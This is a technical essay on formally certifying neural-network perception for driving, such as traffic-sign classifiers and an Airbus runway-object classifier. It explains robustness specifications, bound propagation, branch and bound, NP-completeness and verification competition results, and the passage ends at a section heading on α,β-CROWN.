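# Formal certification of traffic-sign classifiers and of full driving perception: what region-based certificates can offer

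## What is certified and how a proof over a region works

Formal certification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network gives an acceptable output for every input in a region. A region is a described set of inputs, such as all images within a given pixel change of one photograph, or all views of a sign from a range of camera positions. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers set by training on examples instead of writing rules by hand. They usually test a network by counting its errors on images that weren't used in training, but this covers only the images tested, not a whole region.

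Interest in such proofs grew with the discovery of adversarial examples, inputs changed so slightly that a person would ignore the difference but a network switches its answer. In *When to Trust AI*, a survey of certification methods, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) reproduce a dashboard-camera picture in which turning one pixel green flips the classification from a red traffic light to a green one. They concede that this example is arguably artificial, but they also include a physical attack in which somebody altered the digit 3 on a real sign. A proof over the region around a photograph covers every such input inside that region, including those that a test set of many thousand photographs can easily miss.

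Most proofs so far concern small networks, often traffic-sign classifiers. A vehicle depends on a much larger system, its perception stack, which is the whole chain of networks and software that turns sensor data into a list of objects, signs and free space for the driving planner. Engineers and researchers disagree about what to do about this gap. Some would certify only small modules, some would redesign whole networks to make proofs possible, some would accept approximate guarantees, and some would certify one part and check the rest while the car drives. The guarantees each approach can offer depend on exactly what a proof covers and why proofs come to require so much computation.

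### From the camera frame to the driving decision

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, describe the common design as a perception system of trained classifiers that feeds a control or planning system. They note that methods exist for checking planning systems, but the planner acts on the perception system's output, so without a guarantee about perception, any assurance about the whole vehicle is weaker.

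In a camera-based sign-reading system, a detector first draws boxes around the signs in each frame. A sign classifier then names the sign in each box. A tracker links images of the same physical sign across successive frames, so that a single blurred image does not decide the result. Sensor fusion combines this result with data from other cameras, radar, laser scanners or a map, and the planner then chooses a speed and a path. Reading signs is a small part of driving perception. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) also lists vehicle detection, lane segmentation, laser-based perception, localisation with mapping, and the prediction of other road users' paths. Some recent designs combine several of these steps in one network, which leaves no separate sign classifier to certify.

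A sign classifier receives only a cropped image of one sign. The standard dataset is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which *Man vs. Computer* describes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues recorded about ten hours of daytime video on German roads in 2010, using a camera of 1360 × 1024 pixels. They cut out the signs with a margin of about 10 per cent, which produced 51,840 images in 43 classes. The Institut für Neuroinformatik, which hosts the benchmark, defines the task as assigning one class label to each single-sign image. Its companion benchmark for detectors, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, supplies 900 full images with zero to six signs in each.

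Before the classifier runs, a person or another system has already decided that there is a sign and where it is. The network that won the 2011 classification contest scaled each cut-out to 48 × 48 pixels in three colours, or 6,912 numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in the full frame. Two of its errors came from inaccurate annotations that left the sign off-centre, and a poor detector would cause the same fault on the road. The list of labels is also fixed. Stallkamp and colleagues began with 70 classes and dropped those with too few examples, so a classifier trained on the remaining 43 has to give one of those 43 labels to any sign from the other 27 classes. They also cite a 2010 system that detected and classified 48 kinds of sign with an overall accuracy of 85.3 per cent, although its classifier alone had an error rate below 9 per cent.

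Full perception networks are also much larger than single sign classifiers. The three sign classifiers in VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verification programs, have 905,120, 1,005,584 and 1,775,264 parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The layer table of the 2011 sign-recognition winner implies about 1.5 million for a single network. Its accuracy of 99.46 per cent was achieved by a committee of such networks; the training times suggest around 25 of them, or close to 40 million parameters in all. For full perception networks, I can give only rough orders of magnitude: tens of millions of parameters for an object detector together with the layers that extract its image features, and billions for recent driving models that build on vision-language models. The contest includes VGG-16, which has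 138 million parameters, but this is an older general image classifier. One of the contest's object detectors is a cut-down version of YOLO, a well-known family of detectors, with an input of only 52 × 52 pixels.

The outputs grow too, from 43 scores for a sign classifier to 21,125 numbers for even the miniature YOLO. Those numbers encode five candidate boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, and anyone certifying the network must first define which combinations of them count as correct.

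### Three uses of the word "certify"

The phrase "a certified sign classifier" can mean very different things to different people. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use certification to mean a provable guarantee, obtained by an algorithm, about individual decisions of a network with fixed weights. They offer it as one tool in a wider safety process that also needs regulation and somebody who is accountable.

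A safety engineer uses the word more broadly, to mean the judgement that a system is acceptably safe within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is approved for. The engineer supports that judgement with a written argument. A proof about a network can be one piece of evidence in that argument, alongside road tests, hazard analyses and hardware failure rates.

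Certification can also mean the legal act by which an authority permits a type of vehicle or aircraft to operate. Collins Aerospace, which contributed a benchmark to the competition, uses this sense in the report by Ladner and colleagues when it writes that products using machine learning need high-assurance methods to win approval from certification authorities. For road vehicles, the equivalent is type approval, which has its own rules.

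A region-based certificate is a mathematical guarantee about every input in a region, or about a stated share of them. The mathematics cannot establish whether the certificate counts as evidence in a safety argument or for an authority.

### Regions, specifications and local robustness

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, called the specification. The specification is that every input in a given region leads to an output that meets a given condition.

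For some networks engineers can write such statements straight from the purpose of the device. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five numbers that describe the positions and courses of two aircraft, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved among other things that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is sufficiently far away. Nobody can write the matching statement for a stop sign, because no formula over pixel values picks out exactly the images that show one. Verifiers of image networks therefore mostly fall back on local robustness, the property that the network's answer stays the same for every input in a region around one given input. In the form that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use, with $c$ for the correct class:

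$$\forall x' \in B_p(x,\varepsilon):\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x') = c$$

Here $x$ is one photograph as a list of pixel values, $f_i(x')$ is the network's score for class $i$ on the altered image $x'$, and $B_p(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of images within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. With $p=\infty$ the distance is the largest change in any single pixel value, so each pixel may move up or down by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, and the region is a box. With $p=2$ it is the straight-line distance. For a sign classifier, the formula combines 42 claims, one for each rival sign. Each claim is that the margin, which is the correct sign's score minus the rival's, stays above zero over the whole region.

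Even a tiny region contains too many images to test them all. If each of the 6,912 values of a 48 × 48 colour image can stay the same or change by one step up or down, the region holds up to $3^{6912}$ images, a number with about 3,300 digits.

The formula applies to only one photograph. Researchers repeat the proof for many test photographs and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that are also proved robust at a given radius. This statistic still describes only those photographs. The formula also requires the network's answer to be correct, so somebody has to supply the correct label. Some definitions omit the label and require only that the answer stay constant across the region, so a network that classifies a stop sign as a yield sign throughout the region satisfies them.

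Kouvaros and Lomuscio define regions by shifts and changes of scale, contrast and brightness instead of boxes of pixel changes, which they argue better reflects what happens when cameras are used. In their example of a handwritten digit, a brightened copy is at a distance of 17.16 from the original, and a copy with random noise is at 16.02. A pixel region wide enough to include the harmless brightened copy therefore also includes the noisy one, whose correct label is much less clear. Their region has only a few free parameters, such as two for a shift and two for contrast and brightness. They tested the method on a digit classifier, not on road scenes.

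Given a specification, a verifier returns one of three verdicts: proved, refuted with a counterexample, or unknown. A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete method may return "unknown" for a true property, which wastes effort, but any property it proves is true. Kouvaros and Lomuscio still insist on completeness because it guarantees that the method will, given enough time, find any misclassification that exists. With a time limit, a complete method also returns "unknown" on hard problems.

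Even when a verification method is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and two of its benchmarks exist mainly to catch verifiers that claim false proofs. Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verification algorithms treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the computer that runs it works in finite precision, so the exact and computed classifications can differ very close to a decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules for counterexamples in 2026 for this reason, but they admit that none of their rules removes the problem entirely.

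### A proof worked through on two neurons

Two neurons are enough to show how the main methods work and where they lose precision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate their survey with a small network whose first layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, lets a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0; the neuron is "on" in the former case and "off" in the latter. Give these two neurons a single output,

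$$y = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

and read y as the margin between the right sign and its closest rival. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are the changes to two pixels, each between −r and r. The specification is that y stays above 0 everywhere in this square. At the centre, where nothing has changed, y is 2.5.

All the methods below look for a lower bound, a number that y cannot fall below anywhere in the region. If that number is positive, the property is proved. The methods that need little computation find it by bound propagation, which computes limits on the network's values layer by layer.

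The simplest version uses intervals. At r = 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and the same holds for the difference. Subtracting both maxima from 2.5 gives a lower bound of −1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the interval method ignores the fact that the two neurons share their inputs. It assumes that both reach 2 together, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

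Linear bounds keep it. In place of a pair of numbers they enclose each neuron between two straight lines, which remain functions of the inputs. For a neuron whose incoming value z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the lowest straight line that lies above ReLU(z) over that range is

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

With l = −2 and u = 2 it becomes z/2 + 1. (A lower line is also necessary in general, wherever a neuron enters the output with a positive weight; here both weights are negative, so only the upper line matters.) Add the upper lines of the two neurons and the x₂ terms cancel:

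$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1 = x_1+2 \le 3$$

The lower bound on y is now 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, which is better but still not a proof. The remaining loss comes from the gap between the line and the graph of the ReLU. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, for example, each neuron outputs 1, but the line allows 1.5.

To close that gap, a verifier has to treat a neuron's "on" and "off" states separately. When x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, the first neuron is off and contributes nothing. The second can reach 2 at most, so y is at least 0.5, and the property holds on this half of the square without splitting on the second neuron. In the half where the first neuron is on, linear bounds give −0.5 again, so the verifier has to split once more. With both neurons on, y equals 2.5 − 2x₁, and with only the first on, y equals 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂). Both are at least 0.5. These three cases cover the whole square, which proves the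 property. The value 0.5 is also the true minimum, which y attains along the edge x₁ = 1.

This procedure, called branch and bound, splits an unproved problem into cases and bounds each case until all are settled. The same arithmetic for a general r gives the largest r that each method can certify.

| Method | Lower bound on y | Bound at r = 1 | Proves y > 0 for r below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 − 4r | −1.5 | 0.625 |
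| Linear bounds | 2.5 − 3r | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Splitting into three cases | 2.5 − 2r | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The network is the same in every row. A user who has only intervals would report a robust radius just under 0.625, half the true one, and might mistake the coarseness of the method for fragility in the network. No method can prove the property beyond r = 1.25, because it is false there. For example, at r = 1.3 the input x₁ = 1.3, x₂ = 0 gives y = −0.1. A certificate could still make the weaker claim that the margin is positive on a certain share of the square. At r = 1.5 that share is about 91 per cent, calculated here by exact geometry, though a statistical certificate would estimate it from random samples.

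The true radius for a real image usually stays unknown, but proofs can raise the lower bound on it and attacks can reduce the upper bound. For one "keep right" sign from the German benchmark, Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a proved radius of 1.463 in straight-line distance, while the best upper bound was about 3.

There is an equivalent way to set up the case analysis, which hands the whole job to an off-the-shelf optimiser. For each neuron it introduces a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. With a for the neuron's output, the constraints at r = 1 are

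$$a \ge 0,\quad a \ge z,\quad a \le 2\delta,\quad a \le z + 2(1-\delta)$$

When δ is 0, the constraints force a = 0, and when δ is 1, they force a = z. They therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and the solver can search for the smallest y. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints together allow a up to z/2 + 1, which is the upper line from before. The quick bound differs from the exact answer only in letting the switches take fractional values.

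A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons. Halving the square at x₂ = 0 raises the linear bound from −0.5 to about −0.17 in each half, which is still negative, so more cuts are needed. This works well enough with two inputs. For a sign image with 6,912 inputs, halving the range of every input once would produce $2^{6912}$ pieces, so verifiers of image networks tend to split on neurons.

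### Undecided neurons and the growth of cases

A neuron requires a choice only if it is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Such a neuron is called undecided or unstable. In the example, both neurons are undecided at every r above 0, because both receive exactly 0 at the centre of the square.

The proof is easier in a square around the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. If each input can vary by 0.2, both neurons receive values between 0.6 and 1.4, so they are on throughout the square. The network then reduces to y = 2.5 − 2x₁, whose minimum is 0.1. Linear bounds find this minimum exactly, because they lose precision only at undecided neurons. Interval bounds give −0.3 and fail even here. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the region as well as the network. The same weights can be trivial to verify around one image and laborious around another, and widening a region tends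 to turn decided neurons into undecided ones.

With k undecided neurons there are up to $2^k$ combinations of on and off, and in the worst case a verifier has to check them all. Twenty undecided neurons allow about a million combinations. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, and $2^{300}$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The sign network that won in 2011 has about 234,000 neurons in its convolutional and hidden layers, according to its layer table. Because a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights all over the image, this network has far fewer parameters per neuron than the ACAS Xu networks. A parameter count can therefore understate how many neurons a proof may have to deal with.

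The worst case does occur, as Katz and colleagues observed in practice. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, traces it to how general-purpose logic solvers encode each ReLU as an "either on or off" alternative, so they may end up working through every combination. Katz and colleagues also found that earlier dedicated tools handled only very small networks, for instance one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their program Reluplex postpones the choice by starting with the linear part of the problem and temporarily letting a neuron's input and output disagree. It then repairs the disagreements one at a time and splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs keep failing. A companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), adds that the bounds derived along the way often show that a neuron is permanently on or off, which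 removes that choice. The worked example avoided its fourth case in another way. With the first neuron off, the bound on y was already above 0, even though the second neuron was still undecided.

### What NP-completeness means for a proof

Katz and colleagues state that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for simple properties, which limits what better bookkeeping can achieve. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. After decades of search nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

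The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The satisfiability problem, the original NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a condition such as "A or not-B or C". In the network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(B − A − C) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(A) − 2·ReLU(A − ½), which is 0 when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 rules out the values in between. An input that makes all these outputs 0 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that always answered quickly would solve every such puzzle quickly. The competition uses networks of this type to test its entrants because the designers know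 the right verdicts in advance.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs gaps in the original proof and strengthens the result by showing that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, for networks with a single layer and very simple specifications. One gap concerned the evidence for a "yes" answer, which is a counterexample in the form of a list of real numbers. A later version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that guessing real numbers is not an effective procedure unless the length of their description is bounded. The repaired proof supplies this bound, and both versions keep the original claim.

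A "yes" means that a counterexample exists, so the region cannot be certified. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. A certificate requires proof that no counterexample exists anywhere in the region, and no known kind of short evidence for this works in every case. A proof by splitting may have to list all its cases, however well the verifier chose them.

Still, the theorem is about the worst network and the worst specification of a given size. It does not imply that a particular sign classifier is hard to verify around a particular photograph. It also does not rule out training networks to have few undecided neurons, or using sound but incomplete methods, which stay fast because they may return "unknown". Katz and colleagues expected poor worst-case behaviour but found that many neurons could be ignored in their experiments, which cut the search by a factor of ten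 or more. Their run times on ACAS Xu still ranged from seconds to days, and some proofs did not finish. The 2026 competition uses the same properties with a limit of 116 seconds each.

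## The case for proving small modules such as sign classifiers

Engineers who would certify only small modules argue that effort should go into proofs that can be finished. A traffic-sign classifier takes an image of fixed size and chooses from a closed list of labels, so they can specify which answers would be wrong and use a complete verification method to find either a proof or a counterexample. A counterexample is also useful because it is a specific image on which the network fails, and the engineers can retrain a small network and repeat the check. They can do this even if the rest of the perception stack cannot be proved correct.

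Verification tools have settled every tested property of some small modules. In the 2026 verification competition, three tools settled all 186 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Ladner and colleagues also describe three networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining working life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. These networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, and some of their properties follow directly from the purpose of the device, such as the requirement that the estimate stay within an expected range for given ranges of readings. Seven tools settled all 62 properties, of which 45 were true and 17 false.

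For road vehicles the sign classifier is the obvious candidate, but the results there are much worse.

### Three binarised sign networks

The competition's sign networks come from *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023). They are binarised, so nearly all their weights, and the values that most layers work on, are either +1 or −1. A binary weight takes one bit of memory instead of the usual 32, so the largest network needs 226 KiB instead of 6,932 KiB. Postovan and Erașcu chose this design for vehicle hardware with little computing power and energy, and kept the number of parameters low partly to make verification easier.

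They trained all three networks on the German benchmark, which has 43 classes. They also tested the two more accurate networks on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only the classes with a German equivalent, which were 23 of the 62 Belgian classes and 15 of the 58 Chinese ones.

| Input image | Parameters | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 1,775,264 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
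| 48 × 48 pixels | 905,120 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 pixels | 1,005,584 | 81.54% | not tested | not tested |

Only one of the three networks has entirely binary parameters. It takes the smallest images and misclassifies nearly one German sign in five. The other two have a few real-valued parameters for batch normalisation, a step that rescales values between layers. Their accuracy falls by 7 to 15 percentage points on foreign signs, even when the test includes only shared classes. A proof of local robustness around a German photograph does not address that drop, because a photograph of a Belgian sign lies far outside the region the proof covers.

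Postovan and Erașcu knew of only one earlier verification paper that used traffic-sign data. It introduced OccRob, a method that checks whether a classifier's output stays the same when part of the image is covered. The paper used subsets of the German benchmark and fully connected ReLU networks of 70 to 1,300 neurons, without the convolutional layers that image classifiers normally have. Postovan and Erașcu found in their own experiments that accuracy was low with fully connected layers because these did not capture the features of signs well enough.

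For each of the three networks, they drew three test photographs at random and wrote one property per photograph for each of five pixel radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), making 45 properties in all. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 10 lets a pixel with the value 24 take any value from 14 to 34. For a 30 × 30 colour image, the specification lists 2,700 such ranges. It then defines failure as another sign scoring at least as high as the right one.

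Two details of this format make the properties slightly stricter than a driver would require. A tie between two signs counts as a failure, and ties are more likely in a fully binarised network because its scores are whole numbers. The ranges also include fractional pixel values, which a camera with 256 brightness levels doesn't record, so rounding pixel values to whole numbers might eliminate some counterexamples.

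### How a solver handles binarised layers

A binarised neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then applies the sign function, which outputs +1 if z is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. When the inputs and weights are also binary (+1 or −1), and m of the n inputs match the sign of their weight, z equals 2m − n. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least half of its inputs match. In the second layer of the 30 × 30 network, each neuron has 64 inputs, so it outputs +1 when at least 32 of them match.

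Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers handle counting conditions like this well. Postovan and Erașcu cite a 2018 method that turns a whole binarised network into a Boolean formula for such a solver, but the method had no convolutional layers and was tested only on black-and-white images of handwritten digits. A 2021 extension of the verifier Marabou supported the sign function directly but couldn't handle binarised convolutions. The first layer of a traffic-sign network also doesn't fit a purely Boolean form, because its inputs are ordinary pixel values, and binarising them would drastically reduce accuracy.

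The alternative is the encoding with switches that optimisers use for ReLU. Suppose z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive) over the region. A switch δ, which must be 0 or 1, then gives the output b:

$$b = 2\delta-1,\qquad l\,(1-\delta)\;\le\; z\;\le\; u\,\delta$$

When δ is 1, z can't be negative and b is +1. When δ is 0, z can't be positive and b is −1. At z = 0 the encoding allows both values of b, so a solver has to rule one out separately. Letting δ take fractional values again gives the quick bound.

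This bound is much looser for the sign function than for ReLU. For a ReLU neuron with z between −2 and 2, the quick bound at z = 0 allows any output from 0 to 1, although the true output is 0. If the region shrinks until z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the upper limit falls to 0.05. For a sign neuron, the quick bound at z = 0 allows any output from −1 to 1. Because the sign function jumps at zero, shrinking the region doesn't narrow this range as long as z can still fall on either side of zero.

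A tiny example shows the effect on a proof. Take the margin

$$y = 1+\mathrm{sign}(z)-\mathrm{sign}(2z)$$

The two signs always agree, so y is always 1, but the quick linear bounds give a lower limit of −1, whether z ranges from −2 to 2 or from −0.001 to 0.001. Only splitting the problem at z = 0 proves the property. A verifier that fails at one radius on a network with ReLU neurons can usually succeed at a smaller one without splitting, whereas reducing the radius helps with undecided sign neurons only once it is small enough to fix their signs across the whole region.

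A sign neuron that is decided outputs an exact constant, so pixel changes have no effect through it, whereas a ReLU neuron that is on passes them along. If every neuron in the first layer were decided, the proof would be finished immediately. This compensating advantage partly explains the hope that binarised networks would be easy to verify.

Sign neurons are unlikely to keep the same output across the whole region at the radii in the benchmark. Each neuron in the first layer of the 30 × 30 network adds up 27 pixel values, with weights of +1 or −1. On an evenly dark patch where every value is 24, a neuron with 14 positive and 13 negative weights receives z = 24. At radius 1 the sum can move by 27 in either direction, which is enough to change its sign. At radius 15 it can move by 405, so a neuron over this patch keeps its output only if at least 22 of its 27 weights have the same sign. The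 layer sizes imply about 36,000 sign neurons in this network, even though more than 99 per cent of its parameters belong to the final layer.

Max pooling, which the two more accurate networks use, replaces a small block of values with the largest one, and which value is largest can change within the region. The larger of two numbers a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), so the maximum of four values can be as hard to bound as three more ReLU neurons. If all the values are binary, finding the maximum only requires checking whether any of them is +1.

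After training, batch normalisation only multiplies by a fixed number and adds another, so linear bounds can represent it exactly. It can still widen the gap between the lower and upper bounds if its output is not binarised afterwards, since a factor of 5 turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 10. A logical encoding must absorb the real-valued parameters of batch normalisation into the neurons' thresholds, so a neuron might need 37 matches instead of 32.

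These layers also weaken the promise of completeness on which the case for small modules relies. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a statement by the developers of PyRAT, a competing verifier, that it always eventually reaches a true or false verdict, but they claim this only for ReLU networks.

### No proofs in 2023 or in 2026

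According to Postovan and Erașcu, no tool from the 2022 competition could handle their networks. In 2023, four of seven tools returned answers. Each property had a time limit of 480 seconds, and together these limits add up to the six hours the competition allows for a set of problems.

| Tool | Proved, 2023 | Refuted, 2023 | Penalties, 2023 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
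| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 31 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou | 0 | 18 | 1 | did not compete | did not compete |
| PyRAT | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not compete | did not compete | did not compete | 0 | 22 |

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition overall, combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second overall and was new that year; its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. NeuralSAT and three more tools also entered the sign problems in 2026, according to their developers, but none of them settled a single property.

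In 2023, tools were penalised for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, heavily enough that Marabou won this part of the contest with only 18 refutations. Postovan and Erașcu were still looking for the cause of the penalties when they published. Rounding is one plausible explanation, because a tiny error in a sum close to 0 can flip a sign neuron from −1 to +1. The organisers now require a counterexample to lie exactly within the region, and no tool received a penalty on the sign networks in 2026. Because the rules had changed, and the photographs, which a script draws at random, may have changed too, the fall from 39 refutations to 36 doesn't show that α,β-CROWN became worse.

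In 2026, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, so at most nine can be true. The properties cover nine photographs at five radii each, and three of those radii are above 3. If at most four photographs had a counterexample at radius 3 or below, the total couldn't exceed 4 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 35. So at least five photographs have one, and a change of 3 levels out of 255 is practically invisible. Some of these failures could be ordinary errors, because a random draw may include a photograph that the network already misreads. If the specification names the true sign, all five properties for that photograph are false without any change to the pixels.

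The tool gave a definite, checkable answer in 80 per cent of cases, which supporters of small modules could count as a partial success. But every one of those answers was a counterexample, so the most familiar example of a certifiable driving module mostly fails at these radii. A good search can find counterexamples without a proof. Verification differs from testing because it can prove that a region contains no counterexample, and nobody has yet obtained such a proof for these networks.

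Size alone doesn't explain it, since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, in the same competition. Several of those properties allowed only a few pixels to change. The CCTSDB-YOLO problems use a detector for Chinese traffic signs that has about 100,000 parameters. Only two numbers can vary in each region, and four tools settled all 39 properties, proving 11 and refuting 28.

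The remaining argument is that a module that fails can be retrained. The sign benchmark can't test this, because the competition has kept the same three networks since 2023, and Postovan and Erașcu don't describe any training against pixel changes. Results on other small images suggest that retraining would help but would reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report on networks trained to be provable on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. At a radius of 2 levels out of 255, one such network has an accuracy of 83.54 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent. At radius 8, the same design, trained for that radius, reaches 57.19 and 35.49 per cent. Signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, so a sign classifier might do better. Still, radii of 10 and 15 are larger than any these networks were trained for, and a sign classifier with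 an accuracy anywhere near 57 per cent would be useless on the road, however robust it was.

### The Airbus runway-object classifier

A prototype from Airbus is more encouraging, with a more conventional network and regions closer to what a camera meets outdoors. Airbus recorded video on 400 flights over two years for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. While taxiing, pilots have to watch for objects on the ground as well as manage the aircraft and the flight plan, and a classifier could help them. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified one with about 8,000 ReLU neurons. It takes a grey-scale crop of 224 × 224 pixels, reduced to 32 × 32, and labels it aircraft, vehicle, person or "negative" (no object). It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3 per cent).

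They checked three kinds of change around each of those 1,145 images. Noise is the same kind of pixel box as in the sign benchmark, with radius ε. Brightness adds the same number b to all pixels, with b between −β and β. Contrast stretches or compresses the differences from a fixed mean value μ, so that a pixel x becomes

$$\mu + c\,(x-\mu),\qquad 1-\gamma\le c\le 1+\gamma$$

Verifiers usually accept only an independent range for each input, so Elboher and colleagues added a layer in front of the network. For brightness, one extra neuron in this layer holds b and feeds into every pixel with a weight of 1. Fixing the original pixels and letting only b vary gives a pure brightness region, and letting the pixels vary too gives noise and brightness together. For contrast, c is the only input and the values x − μ become its weights, so each image needs a separate network. Contrast also can't be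 combined with noise this way, because the verifier would have to multiply two unknown numbers.

They wanted results for each image at five noise levels from 0 to 0.2 and six brightness levels from 0 to 0.5, which makes 30 combinations. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the smallest nonzero noise level, 0.05, is about 13 steps out of 255.) They didn't have to run all 30, because the regions are nested. A proof of robustness at one combination also covers every combination with no more noise and no more brightness change, while a counterexample also applies to every combination with at least as much of both. A staircase-shaped line therefore separates the proved combinations from the refuted ones on the grid of results. Their algorithm starts in a corner and follows this line, and each answer settles the rest of a row or column. The number of queries therefore grows with the length of the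 grid's sides instead of its area.

They ran the verifier 13,231 times for noise and brightness and deduced the other 59 per cent of the results. For contrast changes, which had nine levels in a single sequence, they repeatedly tested a level near the middle of those still undecided. That took 3,915 runs and avoided 62 per cent of the possible runs. The same reasoning would apply to the sign benchmark, where testing the five radii around a photograph amounts to finding the largest safe one. Three well-chosen queries would always be enough if the verifier could settle each one.

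Even with these savings, the analysis was slow. Elboher and colleagues allowed 6.25 hours for each query and 80 hours for each image. The noise and brightness analysis ran out of time on 48 of the 1,145 images. A car maker could accept such times for a network it rarely changes, but would find them awkward if it had to repeat the analysis after every retraining.

The classifier was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can partly reduce camera noise, whereas weather and time of day are hard to predict. However, a network can never be less robust to brightness than to noise of the same size, because adding 0.1 to every pixel is one of the many changes that a noise level of 0.1 allows. Only the size of the difference is therefore informative. A brightness region has one free number, while the noise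 region has 1,024, and real changes in daylight are much more like brightness changes than noise, at least when they affect the whole image evenly.

The study supports the case for small modules better than the sign benchmark does. It produced both proofs and counterexamples for nearly all the images, on properties that an engineer can explain to a pilot. It also gives some support to the argument about retraining, because Elboher and colleagues say that the tested network isn't meant for real use and that analyses like theirs are helping to develop more robust ones. But the module they could verify misclassifies about one image in seven even without any perturbation, and proving robustness around the correctly classified images doesn't fix those errors.

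### When the crop is wrong

Both studies start from correctly cropped images. Postovan and Erașcu only classify the sign, and Elboher and colleagues use crops centred on the object. In a vehicle, a detector must first find and crop the sign, and the proof does not cover its errors. The detector may cut off the edge of a speed-limit sign, include half of a neighbouring sign, or miss the sign altogether. A critic can therefore object that the certificate covers the easier half of the task and assumes that the detector has done the harder half correctly.

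Supporters can reply that every proof about a component has assumptions, and that stating them is a large part of the proof's value. The assumption here can become a requirement on the detector, for example that its box is never off by more than a given number of pixels. Engineers can then extend the region to cover every box that meets the requirement. In the Airbus case, one pixel of the reduced image corresponds to seven pixels of the crop. If the box can be off by up to 21 pixels horizontally and vertically, in steps of seven, there are 7 × 7 = 49 positions, and the engineers can repeat the proof for each. Covering positions in between and errors in the size of the box requires more cases or a region with more free variables, which adds work but doesn't change the method.

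A class for "no object", like the one in the Airbus classifier, also lets the module answer correctly when the detector boxes an empty patch of road. The sign networks have no such class. None of this helps when the detector misses a sign, because the classifier then has no input. To cover that failure, supporters rely on evidence about the detector, such as measured miss rates, or on checks that run while the car drives. They prefer a proof for one component and test results for the other to test results for both.

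## The case for making whole perception networks provable

Other researchers treat the size of a perception network as an engineering problem. They would build faster verifiers, and design and train networks to be easier to verify. A certificate for a whole detector would not have to assume that another component cropped the image correctly. Early verifiers could handle only tiny networks, and α,β-CROWN can now prove some properties of VGG-16, which gives this view some support.

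### How α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds

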